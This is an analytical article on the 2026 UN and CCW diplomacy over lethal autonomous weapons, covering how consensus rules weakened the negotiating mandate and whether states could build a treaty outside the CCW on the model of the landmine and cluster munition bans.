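| Year | What the resolution asked for | First Committee (yes–no–abstain) | Plenary (yes–no–abstain) |
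|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | States' views, for a report by the Secretary-General | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 |
| 2024 | Consultations in New York | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 |
| 2025 | Completion of the CCW group's draft elements | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |
| 2026 | CCW negotiations on "an instrument" | 163–5–9 | Normally votes in December |

The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) gives the plenary figures for 2025. Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) reports that five governments voted no in committee on 29 October 2026: the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel. South Africa presumably voted yes, since it says it wants a binding instrument.

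Support in the committee barely changed as its requests became more demanding. In 2023 members asked the Secretary-General to collect opinions, which committed nobody to anything. In 2026, less than three weeks before the conference that would decide whether to start negotiations, they called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations". That resolution got only one vote fewer than the 2023 one.

The United States changed sides during those years. It voted yes in 2023 and no in 2026.

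### What a yes vote promises

The resolutions are not binding, and the 2026 text uses the word "instrument", which can mean a treaty or a voluntary declaration. A government could therefore vote yes in New York in October and argue for voluntary guidelines in Geneva in November without contradicting the resolution.

Britain, Japan and South Korea did not vote no in October. But according to Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, two European Union diplomats told Politico that all three resisted binding rules at the conference.

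A government that sincerely wants negotiations may still not join the resulting treaty. It may dislike the final text, or its parliament may refuse to approve the treaty. The United States helped negotiate the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests and was the first to sign it, but the Senate rejected it three years later.

The number of states counted as supporting a treaty depends on how support is measured. Going by the October vote, it is 163. Campaigners list 130 states that have signalled support for a new treaty, and Stop Killer Robots counted 98 in favour of a binding instrument halfway through the Geneva conference. By September 2026, over 70 had accepted the expert group's work as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research, the monitoring arm of Stop Killer Robots.

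Of these, the count of 98 is probably the best guide to what governments wanted in Geneva. It comes from an organisation with an interest in a high number, but Reuters independently put the figure at "some 100". If all 98 are parties to the CCW, they make up about three-quarters of its members. That would be enough to win a vote, but the convention does not hold votes.

### A protocol in one year or two

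Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed the fastest timetable, with 25 days of negotiations over three sessions in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year, as Løvold reported in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026). The protocol would have become the convention's sixth. The seven countries did not say which weapons it should ban, and proposed that negotiators start from the elements the expert group had adopted in September.

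Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the conference committee on the subject, suggested a slower schedule. His draft mandate of 23 October provided for 15 days of talks in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by 2028. That was only five more days in total than the seven states wanted, but it would have given reluctant governments an extra year to agree or to delay.

Supporters care about deadlines because they expect a treaty to become harder to agree on. "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," said Frederico Meyer, Brazil's disarmament ambassador, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). An army that has bought thousands of autonomous drones and trained its crews on them will resist a ban more than one that is still testing prototypes. Egypt asked in October for negotiations with a fixed end date, while Norway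 cared more about content and wanted a mandate for "prohibitions and regulations".

Most of these governments also have a self-interested reason to want a treaty. None of the seven sponsors is a major military power, so a treaty would take little from their armies and might protect their people from other countries' weapons. Pakistan has a more specific motive, because its rival India can spend far more on new military technology and limits on that technology would help Pakistan. Pakistan told the conference on Tuesday that its decision "makes or breaks the credibility of this convention".

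Nigeria also backs a treaty, although its forces fly armed drones against insurgents. Its defence minister, Christopher Musa, called in September for rules that preserve "meaningful human control", the phrase the South African delegation used in Arusha about two weeks later. A government can support that demand without changing how it fights if its pilots choose every target.

### Britain, France and Germany

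None of Europe's three largest military powers backed a binding protocol. Anonymous diplomats from other governments told Politico that Britain opposed binding rules, though their second-hand account may miss qualifications that British diplomats would have added. France proposed a "hybrid document", only part of which would bind states, and Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol.

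France and Germany had looked more committed a year earlier, when they were among the 42 countries that declared themselves ready to negotiate. But the joint statement called the draft a basis for negotiating "an instrument" and did not say the instrument had to be binding, so the two governments could sign it and still oppose a protocol. For the same reason, some of the 70 or more states that later took a similar position may not want a treaty either.

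The French idea could follow the two-tier approach, with the bans, which mostly repeat existing law, in a binding part and the conditions on where and how long a weapon may search in a voluntary part. If France intended this division, it would accept few new legal duties and supporters could say they had a treaty, but commanders would still have no binding limit on a six-hour search over farmland.

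All three countries are rearming because of Russia and rely on their alliance with the United States, which opposes binding rules. They also have companies to protect, such as the German firm Helsing, which makes AI-equipped strike drones and has supplied them to Ukraine. The three could still join a treaty, but these pressures make a text that the United States could accept more attractive than one it would reject.

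British voters may be readier for a treaty than their government. In a poll published in October, 94% of British respondents supported an international treaty to control AI weapons. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a treaty, ran the poll with the polling company Dynata. A treaty to "control" weapons is easy to support in a survey, and people might answer differently if asked whether Britain should accept limits that Russia rejects.

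### Why the United States and Russia held out

On the first day of the conference, the United States proposed five more years of talks on voluntary guidelines. It argued that existing law was sufficient, but the Pentagon was also unlikely to accept limits on weapons that its Autonomous Warfare Command, set up in October, had barely begun to use.

American planners also worry about a war with China in the western Pacific. China can build more ships, missiles and drones than the United States can send there, and its jammers would probably cut many of the links between remote pilots and their aircraft. One American answer to both problems is to use large numbers of drones that find their own targets. In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems for that purpose.

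Russia's interest is more immediate. If Ukrainian investigators are right about the attack in Zaporizhzhia, Russia already uses drones that choose their own targets, and negotiations would have covered those weapons in the middle of a war. Ukraine is testing similar systems, so Russia could in theory gain from limits on both sides. But neither country has much reason to trust the other to keep to limits that would be hard to check.

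A CCW protocol binds only the states that accept it, so either government could have stayed out of a treaty without vetoing it. But both had reasons to block one, because a treaty could still affect them through their allies and customers. A NATO member that joined might refuse to let American autonomous weapons operate from its bases, and countries that had joined would stop buying banned systems. Critics can also cite a treaty against countries that stay out of it. The United States never joined the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, and its officials have had to defend that decision ever since.

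Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told Reuters that the blocking states were "acting in the interests of tech bosses and arms profiteers". Military rivalry is enough to explain the American and Russian positions, although companies would lose sales under a strict treaty. Russia's opposition in particular does not depend on lobbying by technology companies.

### China, India, Israel and Ukraine

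China has supported a ban in principle for years but has defined the banned weapons very narrowly. In a 2022 working paper for the expert group, it listed five features of an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon, including that nobody can stop it once it starts and that it expands its own abilities by learning. Hardly any army would want such a weapon. The farmland drone that switches itself off at noon would arguably fall outside the ban, because its mission ends on schedule.

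This position lets China present itself as more responsible than the United States while continuing to develop nearly everything its armed forces want. China abstained in the 2023 votes and was not among the five opponents in October 2026.

India voted no in 2023, when it considered a binding treaty premature and argued that the CCW was the right forum. It did not vote no in October 2026. India has disputed borders with both China and Pakistan, and it does not want to give up a technology that China is developing quickly. Its experience with the nuclear non-proliferation treaty also matters, because that treaty divided the world into states that had tested nuclear weapons by 1967 and those that had not. India could see an early ban on autonomous weapons in a similar way if countries that were ahead kept their advantage.

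Israel moved in the opposite direction, from abstaining in 2023 to voting no in 2026. It has a small population and uses technology to make up for having fewer soldiers than its potential enemies. Its large arms industry sells the Harpy, a weapon that hunts radars. South Korea and Japan, which diplomats named to Politico along with Israel, presumably also worry about having too few soldiers, since both have ageing populations and trouble filling their ranks. Türkiye exports drones with autonomous functions.

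Ukraine was not among the opponents either, although it has as strong a reason as any country to avoid limits on these weapons. It is outnumbered, Russia jams its drones, and its developers are working on systems that select targets. Other countries near Russia have become warier of weapons treaties. In 2025 Poland, Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania decided to leave the anti-personnel mine ban because they feared a Russian attack. They had joined when Europe seemed safer, and their departure shows that support for limits on useful weapons can fade when countries feel threatened.

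### A dispute over who could speak

The conference almost failed before it reached autonomous weapons. The week before, two annual CCW meetings on mines, booby traps and explosive remnants of war had ended without adopting their agendas. In *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, Løvold (2026) attributes this to Russia's demand to limit when observer organisations could speak.

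Russia's main target was the European Union (EU), which has attended as an observer since 1995 and has often used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Russia wanted to confine observers to a single slot at the end of the day and require them to speak "in a non-politicised manner". If any member complained that an observer had broken this rule, the whole slot would end.

Ireland, speaking as holder of the EU Council presidency, called this "a prospective veto" over what observers say. The United States also objected, so the two main opponents of a treaty were not acting together on everything. Many international bodies would have settled the dispute by a vote, but the CCW's practice is to decide even its agenda and timetable by consensus.

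On Monday 16 November, Russia objected to the conference agenda. Delegates got around the objection by discussing autonomous weapons informally behind closed doors, and kept out observers, including the EU. Accounts of the week are incomplete partly because the public could no longer watch the talks.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how the mandate changed. Magnus Løvold writes for Lex International, an organisation that favours new law on AI weapons, and relies partly on what people told him about closed meetings. Reuters saw a Friday draft that matches his description of it, and Politico reported the same final wording, but the steps between about 6 p.m. on Friday and 3:30 a.m. on Saturday are known mostly from his account.

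| When | What states would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate | A draft protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | A "protocol" or "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | Negotiate | A protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
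| About 2:00 on Saturday | Negotiate, by consensus | An instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 on Saturday | Elaborate, by consensus | An instrument |

Early in the week, a clear majority supported Schialer's proposal, while a dozen states wanted the one-year deadline instead. By Thursday evening, delegates had put all the proposal's operative parts in square brackets, which mark words that someone has not accepted. One of the bracketed alternatives, "consider and formulate", came from the expert group's 2023 mandate, so accepting it would have meant continuing what states had already been doing for three years.

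Delegates also disagreed about whether the text should contain new rules. Under one heavily qualified sentence, the text would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add rules only "where necessary". A government that thinks existing law is sufficient could accept that sentence and then argue at every session that no new rule was necessary.

On Friday afternoon someone proposed a "framework protocol", but hardly anyone seemed to know what that meant. The CCW is already a framework, so a framework protocol might have been a set of principles to be followed by further agreements. The Friday draft asked states to develop further rules "progressively", without requiring a binding text immediately.

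The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) reports that the talks ran past their 6 p.m. deadline, and that Russian and American delegates gathered around the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, as it approached. One diplomat saw positions converging, while another called them "very, very entrenched".

Treaty supporters made their largest concessions over the next hours. They first dropped the word "framework", which would have left an ordinary protocol. They then offered an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol", and later removed that presumption. This last version was close to what France had wanted and still guaranteed that at least part of the result would be binding.

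By about two in the morning, the draft no longer included that guarantee. It said states would negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", but a voluntary text can list prohibitions too. Russia reportedly objected to both that phrase and the word "negotiate". The objection to "prohibitions and restrictions" was odd, since the CCW's full name begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions". By 3:30, both terms had been removed.

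The head of the Russian delegation had reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions allowing negotiations of any kind. This may have been true, but some delegates suspected it was a bargaining tactic. The tactic is a familiar one, since a diplomat who lacks permission to negotiate cannot be talked into a compromise, and other delegations cannot check the instructions.

### Why 127 states gave way to one

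Under majority voting, sponsors need to persuade only enough governments to win the vote. Opponents can vote no and usually stay out of the resulting agreement. Under consensus, every government has to find the text tolerable, so the sponsors have to keep bargaining with the government that likes it least. The other 127 parties can affect the outcome only by changing that government's mind.

Supporters of a treaty had more to lose than Russia if the talks failed, so they had more reason to give way. The expert group's mandate ended with the conference. Without a new one, the CCW would have had no group working on autonomous weapons, and supporters would have lost the forum in which they had spent years building a text. Russia would have gone on developing its drones as before.

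The countries negotiating against Russia also made it obvious that they feared leaving with nothing. "We cannot leave the table with empty hands," Meyer said on Friday, while the talks were still going on. A Brazilian diplomat later told Politico that this fear was why countries such as Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions in the final hours. Once Russia's delegates knew that the other side would accept almost anything over no deal, they could wait for the next concession.

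Each of the 98 states that wanted a binding instrument also had a veto over the final wording. Stop Killer Robots had encouraged them to use it, urging states before the conference to reject any mandate that left the outcome open, which it called "a meaningless waste of resources". No state rejected the wording. A veto would have made the talks fail, and most treaty supporters did not want that.

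Russia could have blocked everything, but it accepted a weak mandate. A collapse would have brought it most of the blame and given frustrated governments a stronger reason to take the subject to another forum. The weak mandate avoided both, at least for a while, and kept the work in a body where Russia has a veto. Russia might have conceded more if supporters had credibly threatened to leave, but their public anxiety about ending with nothing made any such threat less credible.

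Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, whom Løvold quotes, argues that consensus "has gradually shifted from an aspiration to a requirement". A chair who treats it as an aspiration can press a lone objector to stand aside, but one who treats it as a requirement has to keep rewriting the text. Defenders of the rule answer that it keeps the major military powers in the talks. It did so in November, but those powers then prevented the majority from starting treaty negotiations.

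### What the parties agreed

The group of governmental experts will continue for two more years, with sessions in March and August to September 2027, and will report back in 2028. Its task is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on autonomous weapons under the laws of war. States did not decide whether the instrument would be legally binding. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) says the regulations the group suggests could be binding or optional.

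Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement", though she conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. She urged countries to start work as early as Monday on an instrument that is "as strong as possible", according to KSL's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. Tired negotiators told NPR that the deal was better than nothing and showed that UN disarmament talks could still work.

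The favourable reading has some basis. Under the 2023 mandate, the group was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument". It now has to write the instrument itself. "Elaborate" can also mean drafting a treaty, so the choice of that verb is less of a defeat than it looks. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee, on Russia's proposal, to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted the finished convention in 2024.

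A CCW mandate that leaves open whether the result will be binding can still lead to law, if the governments that matter come to want it. In December 2002, CCW members told an expert group to negotiate "an instrument" on explosive remnants of war, such as unexploded shells, without specifying that it would be binding. A year later they adopted it as a binding protocol.

In both cases, though, the drafters had an advantage that the autonomous weapons group lacks. The cybercrime committee's mandate called for a "convention", which settled the legal status from the start, and the committee could vote if consensus failed. The explosive remnants protocol was mostly about clearing up after a war and did not require armies to give up any weapons, whereas Russia and the United States want to keep developing autonomous weapons.

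Stop Killer Robots criticised the outcome as a "watered-down mandate". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained that states had agreed "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year". The institute published its own response, *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), under the words "Enough is enough". Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, said the decision was "pushing the can down the road for two more years". The International Committee of the Red Cross, which had asked for binding rules within a year, said it regretted the outcome.

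These organisations had campaigned for a treaty and would have criticised almost any weaker result, but they are right on the main point, that negotiations on a binding agreement did not begin in 2026. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted them to start that year. He leaves office at the end of the year, so the campaign will lose one of its most prominent supporters.

Løvold's conclusion that Russia and the United States "got what they had sought" is too strong, at least for the United States. In October, Løvold had expected the two governments to push for voluntary measures, a consensus rule that gave each a veto, and an extension with no firm deadline. They kept the veto but did not get a mandate limited to voluntary measures. The group also has to report in 2028, three years earlier than under the American proposal for five more years of talks.

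The headline also divides the blame more evenly than the details of the night support. Russia reportedly refused to accept the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" in the final hours. The United States had opposed binding rules all week and helped to weaken the text before then, but nobody has reported that it would have blocked the 2 a.m. version on its own. It may not have needed to, since Russia objected first.

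The experts could now draft a strong text and still see it fail, because they too must decide by consensus. One government could object to a ban on weapons that target people, and another to any limit on search time. If the group did finish, the CCW's members would also need consensus to adopt the result as a protocol. Russia could even delay the start. Delegates got around the quarrel over the EU's right to speak by meeting informally, but it could hold up the agenda when the experts return in March.

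## Could willing states make a treaty on their own, and would it work?

The rule that let Russia block negotiations in Geneva applies only within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Governments that want binding rules on autonomous weapons can write them elsewhere, as others did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Members of those two treaties destroyed tens of millions of weapons, but most of the major military powers stayed out and kept theirs. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably restrain its members too, but less reliably, because they would be giving up a use of software rather than a physical object they can destroy.

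### A vote in New York or an invitation from a host

States could get around the veto by going through the UN General Assembly. Sponsors would propose a First Committee resolution convening a negotiating conference and setting its task and dates. A simple majority is usually enough in both the committee and the full Assembly. The committee has finished its work for 2026, so the next ordinary opportunity is October 2027, and talks could open in 2028. Russia and the United States could attend and propose amendments, but other states could outvote them if the conference used the Assembly's rules.

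The resolution would have to set the rules for how the conference makes decisions. For the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons, the Assembly told negotiators to work by consensus, and in March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the text. The sponsors took it back to the Assembly, which adopted it days later by 154 votes to three. A majority can thus adopt a treaty that a few states have blocked, but this one took more than six years from the first resolution. Sponsors of the nuclear weapons ban allowed voting from the start and finished the text within seven months of getting their mandate.

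A government can also simply invite others to negotiate. In October 1996, a few months after CCW members had agreed only on limited restrictions on mines, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged other governments to return to Ottawa and sign a complete ban by the end of 1997. Norway announced a similar process for cluster munitions in November 2006, as a CCW review conference was ending with only a decision to keep talking. Small groups of governments wrote the drafts, and preparatory meetings took place in several capitals. States could take full part in the final conference only after endorsing a declaration that supported its goal, which discouraged governments that only wanted to obstruct.

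After the text is adopted, the two routes are the same. Governments sign the treaty and then ratify it, often after a vote in parliament, and it enters into force once an agreed number have ratified. It binds only the states that join, even if others voted for the text. A widely followed rule may eventually become customary law and bind states that haven't joined, but a state that objected from the beginning can claim an exemption.

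| Treaty | Route | First formal step | Text adopted | Ratifications needed | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmines | Willing states | October 1996 | September 1997 | 40 | March 1999 |
| Cluster munitions | Willing states | February 2007 | May 2008 | 30 | August 2010 |
| Arms trade | General Assembly | December 2006 | April 2013 | 50 | December 2014 |
| Nuclear weapons ban | General Assembly | December 2016 | July 2017 | 50 | January 2021 |

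Most participants at a 2024 conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna appeared to favour leaving the CCW, preferably for the General Assembly, according to Arms Control Today's *Strong Support at Conference for ‘Killer Robot’ Regulation*. The Assembly's main advantage is that every country already has a seat. By September 2026, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations, six of them not CCW members. A conference of willing states is quicker and harder to sabotage, but someone has to pay for it and accept that allies will be annoyed.

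The 163 votes for October's resolution are a poor guide to support for either route, because that resolution asked the CCW to negotiate. Only 113 states voted in the Assembly to start talks on a nuclear weapons ban.

### South Africa in the chair

Under apartheid, South Africa made and exported landmines, and its army laid them in Angola and Namibia. The democratic government announced in February 1997 that it would give them up, and it joined the group of countries steering the Canadian initiative. That May it hosted a conference of African governments at Kempton Park, near Johannesburg, to build support for a ban.

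Jacob Selebi, South Africa's ambassador in Geneva, chaired the final negotiations, which opened in Oslo on 1 September 1997 with almost 90 governments taking full part. The United States' conditions were an exception for Korea, permission to keep the anti-personnel mines that protect its anti-tank mines, a delay of up to nine years and an easier way to leave the treaty. Near the end, Selebi gave the Americans an extra day to find support for these changes. They did not find enough and dropped the proposals. On 18 September the conference adopted the ban without a vote.

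Delegates in Oslo could have settled a dispute by a two-thirds vote, so the Americans had to persuade others or give up. The chair of the 2026 Geneva talks could not call such a vote.

South Africa finished destroying its stockpile that October, before 122 states signed the treaty in Ottawa in December. It was slower on cluster munitions, signing that treaty in December 2008 but not ratifying it until 2015.

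South Africa now defends both treaties. Its September 2025 statement on cluster munitions (South Africa, 2025) expressed concern about "actions that may undermine the integrity and efficacy of the treaty", but acknowledged members' sovereign right to decide whether to stay. It did not name Lithuania, which had left six months earlier. The Africa Group's *Draft Statement to be delivered by South Africa* (2025), written for a meeting on landmines that December, is blunter. It points out that the mine treaty has no provision for suspending obligations, as Ukraine was trying to do.

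### Landmines since the ban

The clearest change is in stockpiles. According to Landmine Monitor (2025), the annual survey by the campaign against mines, 94 members have destroyed more than 55 million anti-personnel mines. Greece and Ukraine still have stockpiles well over a decade after their deadlines.

More than 50 countries once made these mines. The monitor still listed 12 as producers in 2025, but only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appeared to be actively making or developing them. Exports had almost stopped before the United States announced two transfers to Ukraine in late 2024.

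Mine use has been harder to stop. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that the newest survey found new use by Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran. Armed groups also laid mines in 12 countries, 10 of which belong to the mine ban treaty. The treaty forbids member governments from using mines but cannot stop insurgents from building their own.

In 1999, mines and leftover explosives killed or injured more than 9,000 people. By 2013, the recorded number had fallen to about 3,300. It then rose again, reaching 6,929 in 2025, 10% more than in 2024, according to MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026). Just over half of the 2025 casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, neither of which had joined the treaty.

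Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states became the first countries to leave the treaty, completing their withdrawal over the winter of 2025–26. Ukraine could not follow because the treaty delays a withdrawal by a country at war until the war ends, so it announced a "suspension" instead. Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined, but membership still fell from 166 in November 2025 to 162 in November 2026.

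### Cluster munitions since the ban

A cluster munition is a shell, rocket or bomb that scatters small explosives over a wide area, some of which don't explode until somebody picks them up. The treaty against cluster munitions has 112 members. Handicap International's *Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026) reports that 42 members have destroyed all the stocks they declared, a total of 1.49 million munitions containing 179 million smaller explosives.

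According to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions ban treaty under pressure* (2026), no member of the treaty is confirmed to have used cluster munitions since 2008. The one open case is their use in May 2026 in the north of Mali, a member state, where investigators could not establish who was responsible.

States outside the cluster munitions treaty have become less restrained. Common Dreams (2010) reported that between December 2008 and November 2010, campaigners knew of only one serious allegation of use anywhere, an American strike in Yemen. In the year to mid-2026, five governments used the weapons: Russia, Ukraine, Iran, Myanmar and Thailand. Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, 927 of them in Ukraine. All 18 countries that still produce them or reserve the right to do so are outside the treaty.

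### How much did the treaties cause?

The treaties probably caused most of the stockpile destruction. Members had a legal deadline, and it is hard to see why dozens of armies would otherwise have paid to destroy usable weapons in the same few years.

The treaties' effect on what members do in war is less clear. The countries that joined were often those that needed the weapons least, so many might never have used them anyway. Five members of the mine treaty left when they decided they needed mines. Some of the restraint also came before the ban. The United States stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992, five years before the Oslo conference, although campaigners had pushed for that too.

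Casualty figures are the weakest evidence, because they mostly follow wars. They fell after fighting ended in Angola and Cambodia, and rose with the wars in Syria, Myanmar and Ukraine. The mine treaty contributed to the earlier fall, since it obliges members to clear mines from their land and has helped attract money for that work. But in 2024, improvised mines caused 2,077 casualties and factory-made anti-personnel mines 1,540, so many of these casualties would have occurred even if every army had fully complied with the treaty.

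The rise in casualties is therefore evidence that a ban does little in a war between parties that reject it, not that the treaties failed their members.

### What would carry over to autonomous weapons

Landmines were easy to campaign against because anyone could recognise one, and survivors who had lost a leg could tell diplomats what it had done. A person killed by a drone that chose its own target has the same wounds as a person killed by a piloted one. Relatives and the public may never learn which it was, so it will be harder to build outrage at autonomous weapons in particular.

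The older treaties' greatest success was the destruction of stockpiles, which has no close equivalent when the banned part of a weapon is its software. Dedicated sentry guns are an exception, because an army could dismantle them.

Military value is the most serious difference between landmines and autonomous weapons. By 1997, many officers doubted that anti-personnel mines were worth the harm they did to their own troops, but the major powers think autonomy could decide a war. The nuclear weapons ban may be a closer precedent in that respect, and no country with nuclear weapons has joined it.

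In one way, negotiators would have an easier task than they did with the 1997 landmine ban. Most governments could promise not to acquire weapons that select people as targets and not have to change their war plans, as was the case with blinding lasers.

The cluster munitions treaty also shows that willing states can draw fine technical lines, though this one is awkward for a treaty on autonomous weapons. It exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition is fairly heavy, detects and attacks a single target, and can destroy and deactivate itself. Germany's SMArt 155 artillery shell qualifies because it releases two such submunitions, which scan the ground for armoured vehicles and fire at what they find. In 2008, negotiators treated the ability to find a target as a safeguard because it made the weapon less likely to hit everything nearby. Under the definition discussed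 in Geneva, the same ability could make the shell an autonomous weapon.

A two-tier treaty could address this by allowing such shells within limits on area and target type. A complete ban on autonomous weapons would require Germany to scrap a munition that states deliberately exempted from the previous humanitarian treaty.

### Would it only restrain its members?

Critics of a treaty without the big powers argue that the United States, Russia, China and Israel would go on building autonomous weapons, and only countries with few of them would give them up. Robert Trager, a political scientist, told Fortune (2021) that countries are unlikely to abandon the weapons if they fear that a particular adversary will acquire them. The withdrawals from the mine treaty support this. Finland was among the 42 states that declared themselves ready to negotiate on autonomous weapons in September 2025, two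 months after giving notice that it was leaving the mine treaty.

Supporters reply that a ban also puts pressure on states that don't join, first of all through stigma. The Cluster Munition Monitor (2025) cites Israel and Cambodia, which have not joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions but protested when they believed others had used the weapons against them. This is weak evidence, because a country under attack will make any complaint it can. In September 2025, Israel signed a three-year contract to make cluster munitions for the United States. That December, the United States voted for the first time against the annual UN resolution supporting the convention. Only Russia joined it in voting against, while 138 states voted in favour.

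Pressure on suppliers has worked better, at least for a time. Fortune credits the mine treaty with leading many arms makers to stop production. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, stopped making them in 2016, citing few orders and a difficult political climate. Israel said in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped too. The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026) contrasts that announcement with the new American contract. So stigma can lead manufacturers to stop production when sales are already poor, but a large enough order can lead to new production.

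The makers of autonomous weapons have better prospects than Textron had. Governments are spending heavily on drones, and civilian customers also buy the processors and recognition software that these weapons use. A treaty that Germany joined could bind a German drone company, but nothing would oblige Nvidia to stop selling small computers that someone might later put in a weapon.

Allies are the last source of pressure. Stop Killer Robots' *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2025) counts 16 NATO members among the 42 states that declared themselves ready, while Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* counts 14. But allies that join a ban may not hinder American forces much. The cluster munitions treaty lets members fight alongside states that still use the weapons, and the Cluster Munition Monitor (2025)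 reports that some American shipments of these weapons to Ukraine crossed Germany, a member. Allies who want American protection will probably insist on a similar clause.

The critics are therefore mostly right about a war between major powers, but they undervalue restraint by other countries. Most of the countries likely to join would import autonomous weapons rather than develop them. If 100 governments promised not to buy sentry guns that fire at people by themselves, manufacturers would lose much of their potential market. In a war like Sudan's, where both sides fly imported drones, the exporters would matter most, and China, Iran and Türkiye seem unlikely to be among the first to sign.

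### African states as a coalition

Africa's 54 states make up more than a quarter of the UN's 193 members. They could not pass a resolution alone, but together they could bring a treaty into force if it set a threshold like that of the landmine ban, which needed only 40 ratifications. African states have worked together on a weapons ban before. Almost 40 of their governments called for a total ban on cluster munitions at Livingstone, Zambia, in the spring of 2008, and they pressed for it in the final negotiations in Dublin.

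Representatives of the West African bloc ECOWAS supported binding prohibitions and restrictions on autonomous weapons in a communiqué issued in Freetown in 2024, Hassen writes in the allAfrica analysis. In March 2025, the African Union's Peace and Security Council asked for a common African position on AI and an African charter. It has also called for meaningful human control. These statements express support but don't commit any government to a forum or date for negotiations. Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger have since left ECOWAS, so the communiqué now represents fewer governments.

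African governments also do not all vote together. Egypt, Nigeria and Sierra Leone co-sponsored the October 2026 resolution, while Burundi and the Republic of Congo abstained. Burundi had softened its position, having voted no the previous December.

Only about half of Africa's states belong to the CCW. South Africa, Lesotho, Malawi and Sierra Leone do. Egypt and Nigeria, two of the three African co-sponsors, signed it decades ago but appear never to have ratified it, so they can speak in Geneva but have no say in the final decision. Either route outside the CCW would give them a full vote.

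Hassen bases her case for African leadership on a comparison with foreign-made cluster munitions. Five of the 11 cluster munitions treaty members that still have contaminated land are African: Chad, Mali, Mauritania, Somalia and South Sudan. The comparison is strong on who makes the weapons and who suffers from them, but weaker on the kind of harm, because a drone that has struck leaves far less behind that a farmer could step on 20 years later.

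She also suggests that, even without a treaty, African governments could require weapons suppliers to disclose targeting functions and test results, and to have systems reassessed after software changes. Suppliers may refuse these terms to one small buyer but might accept them if a dozen buyers asked for the same ones.

A regional treaty is possible too. In the Treaty of Pelindaba, named after a South African nuclear research site, African states agreed to keep the continent free of nuclear weapons. The treaty opened for signature in 1996 but did not have the 28 ratifications it needed until 2009. A regional ban on autonomous weapons might be easier to agree on than a global one, but it would not bind the countries that sell drones to Africa.

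South Africa would be an obvious organiser for any of these efforts, given its record in Oslo. In 2016 it led the campaign for nuclear ban talks with Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico and Nigeria. Four of those six countries were among the seven governments that proposed a one-year timetable for autonomous weapons in October 2026, as Løvold reported, but the two African countries, Nigeria and South Africa, were not. Nigeria was badly placed to sponsor a CCW mandate because it was not a CCW member, whereas South Africa was.

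### Since the Geneva conference

Campaigners responded to the weak mandate of 21 November by asking governments to leave the forum. The Future of Life Institute urged frustrated states to take the issue "to an assembly where their voices will be heard", presumably the General Assembly. Løvold wrote that states serious about protecting people would now have to act elsewhere.

By early December, no government appeared to have announced talks outside the CCW. Two weeks is a short time, but Norway announced its cluster munitions process before the delegates had gone home. Earlier predictions are also a reason for caution. When CCW talks failed in December 2021, a Stop Killer Robots spokesperson expected countries such as New Zealand or Austria to begin negotiations outside the UN (Al Arabiya, *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots*, 2021). Five years later, both countries were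 still co-sponsoring proposals inside the CCW.

Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, told Deen that a separate process depends on whether the next two years of CCW work produce anything meaningful. Most governments probably see it the same way. The conference president told AFP (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026) that the work should establish which weapons the law can ban and which it can regulate. A government that walked out now would seem to be abandoning talks it had just approved.

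A supporting government could offer now to host a conference in 2028 if the expert group has not produced a binding text by then, and could begin circulating a draft. It could do both while remaining in the CCW. Russia would then have to consider that blocking the text again might lead other states to negotiate a treaty at that conference.
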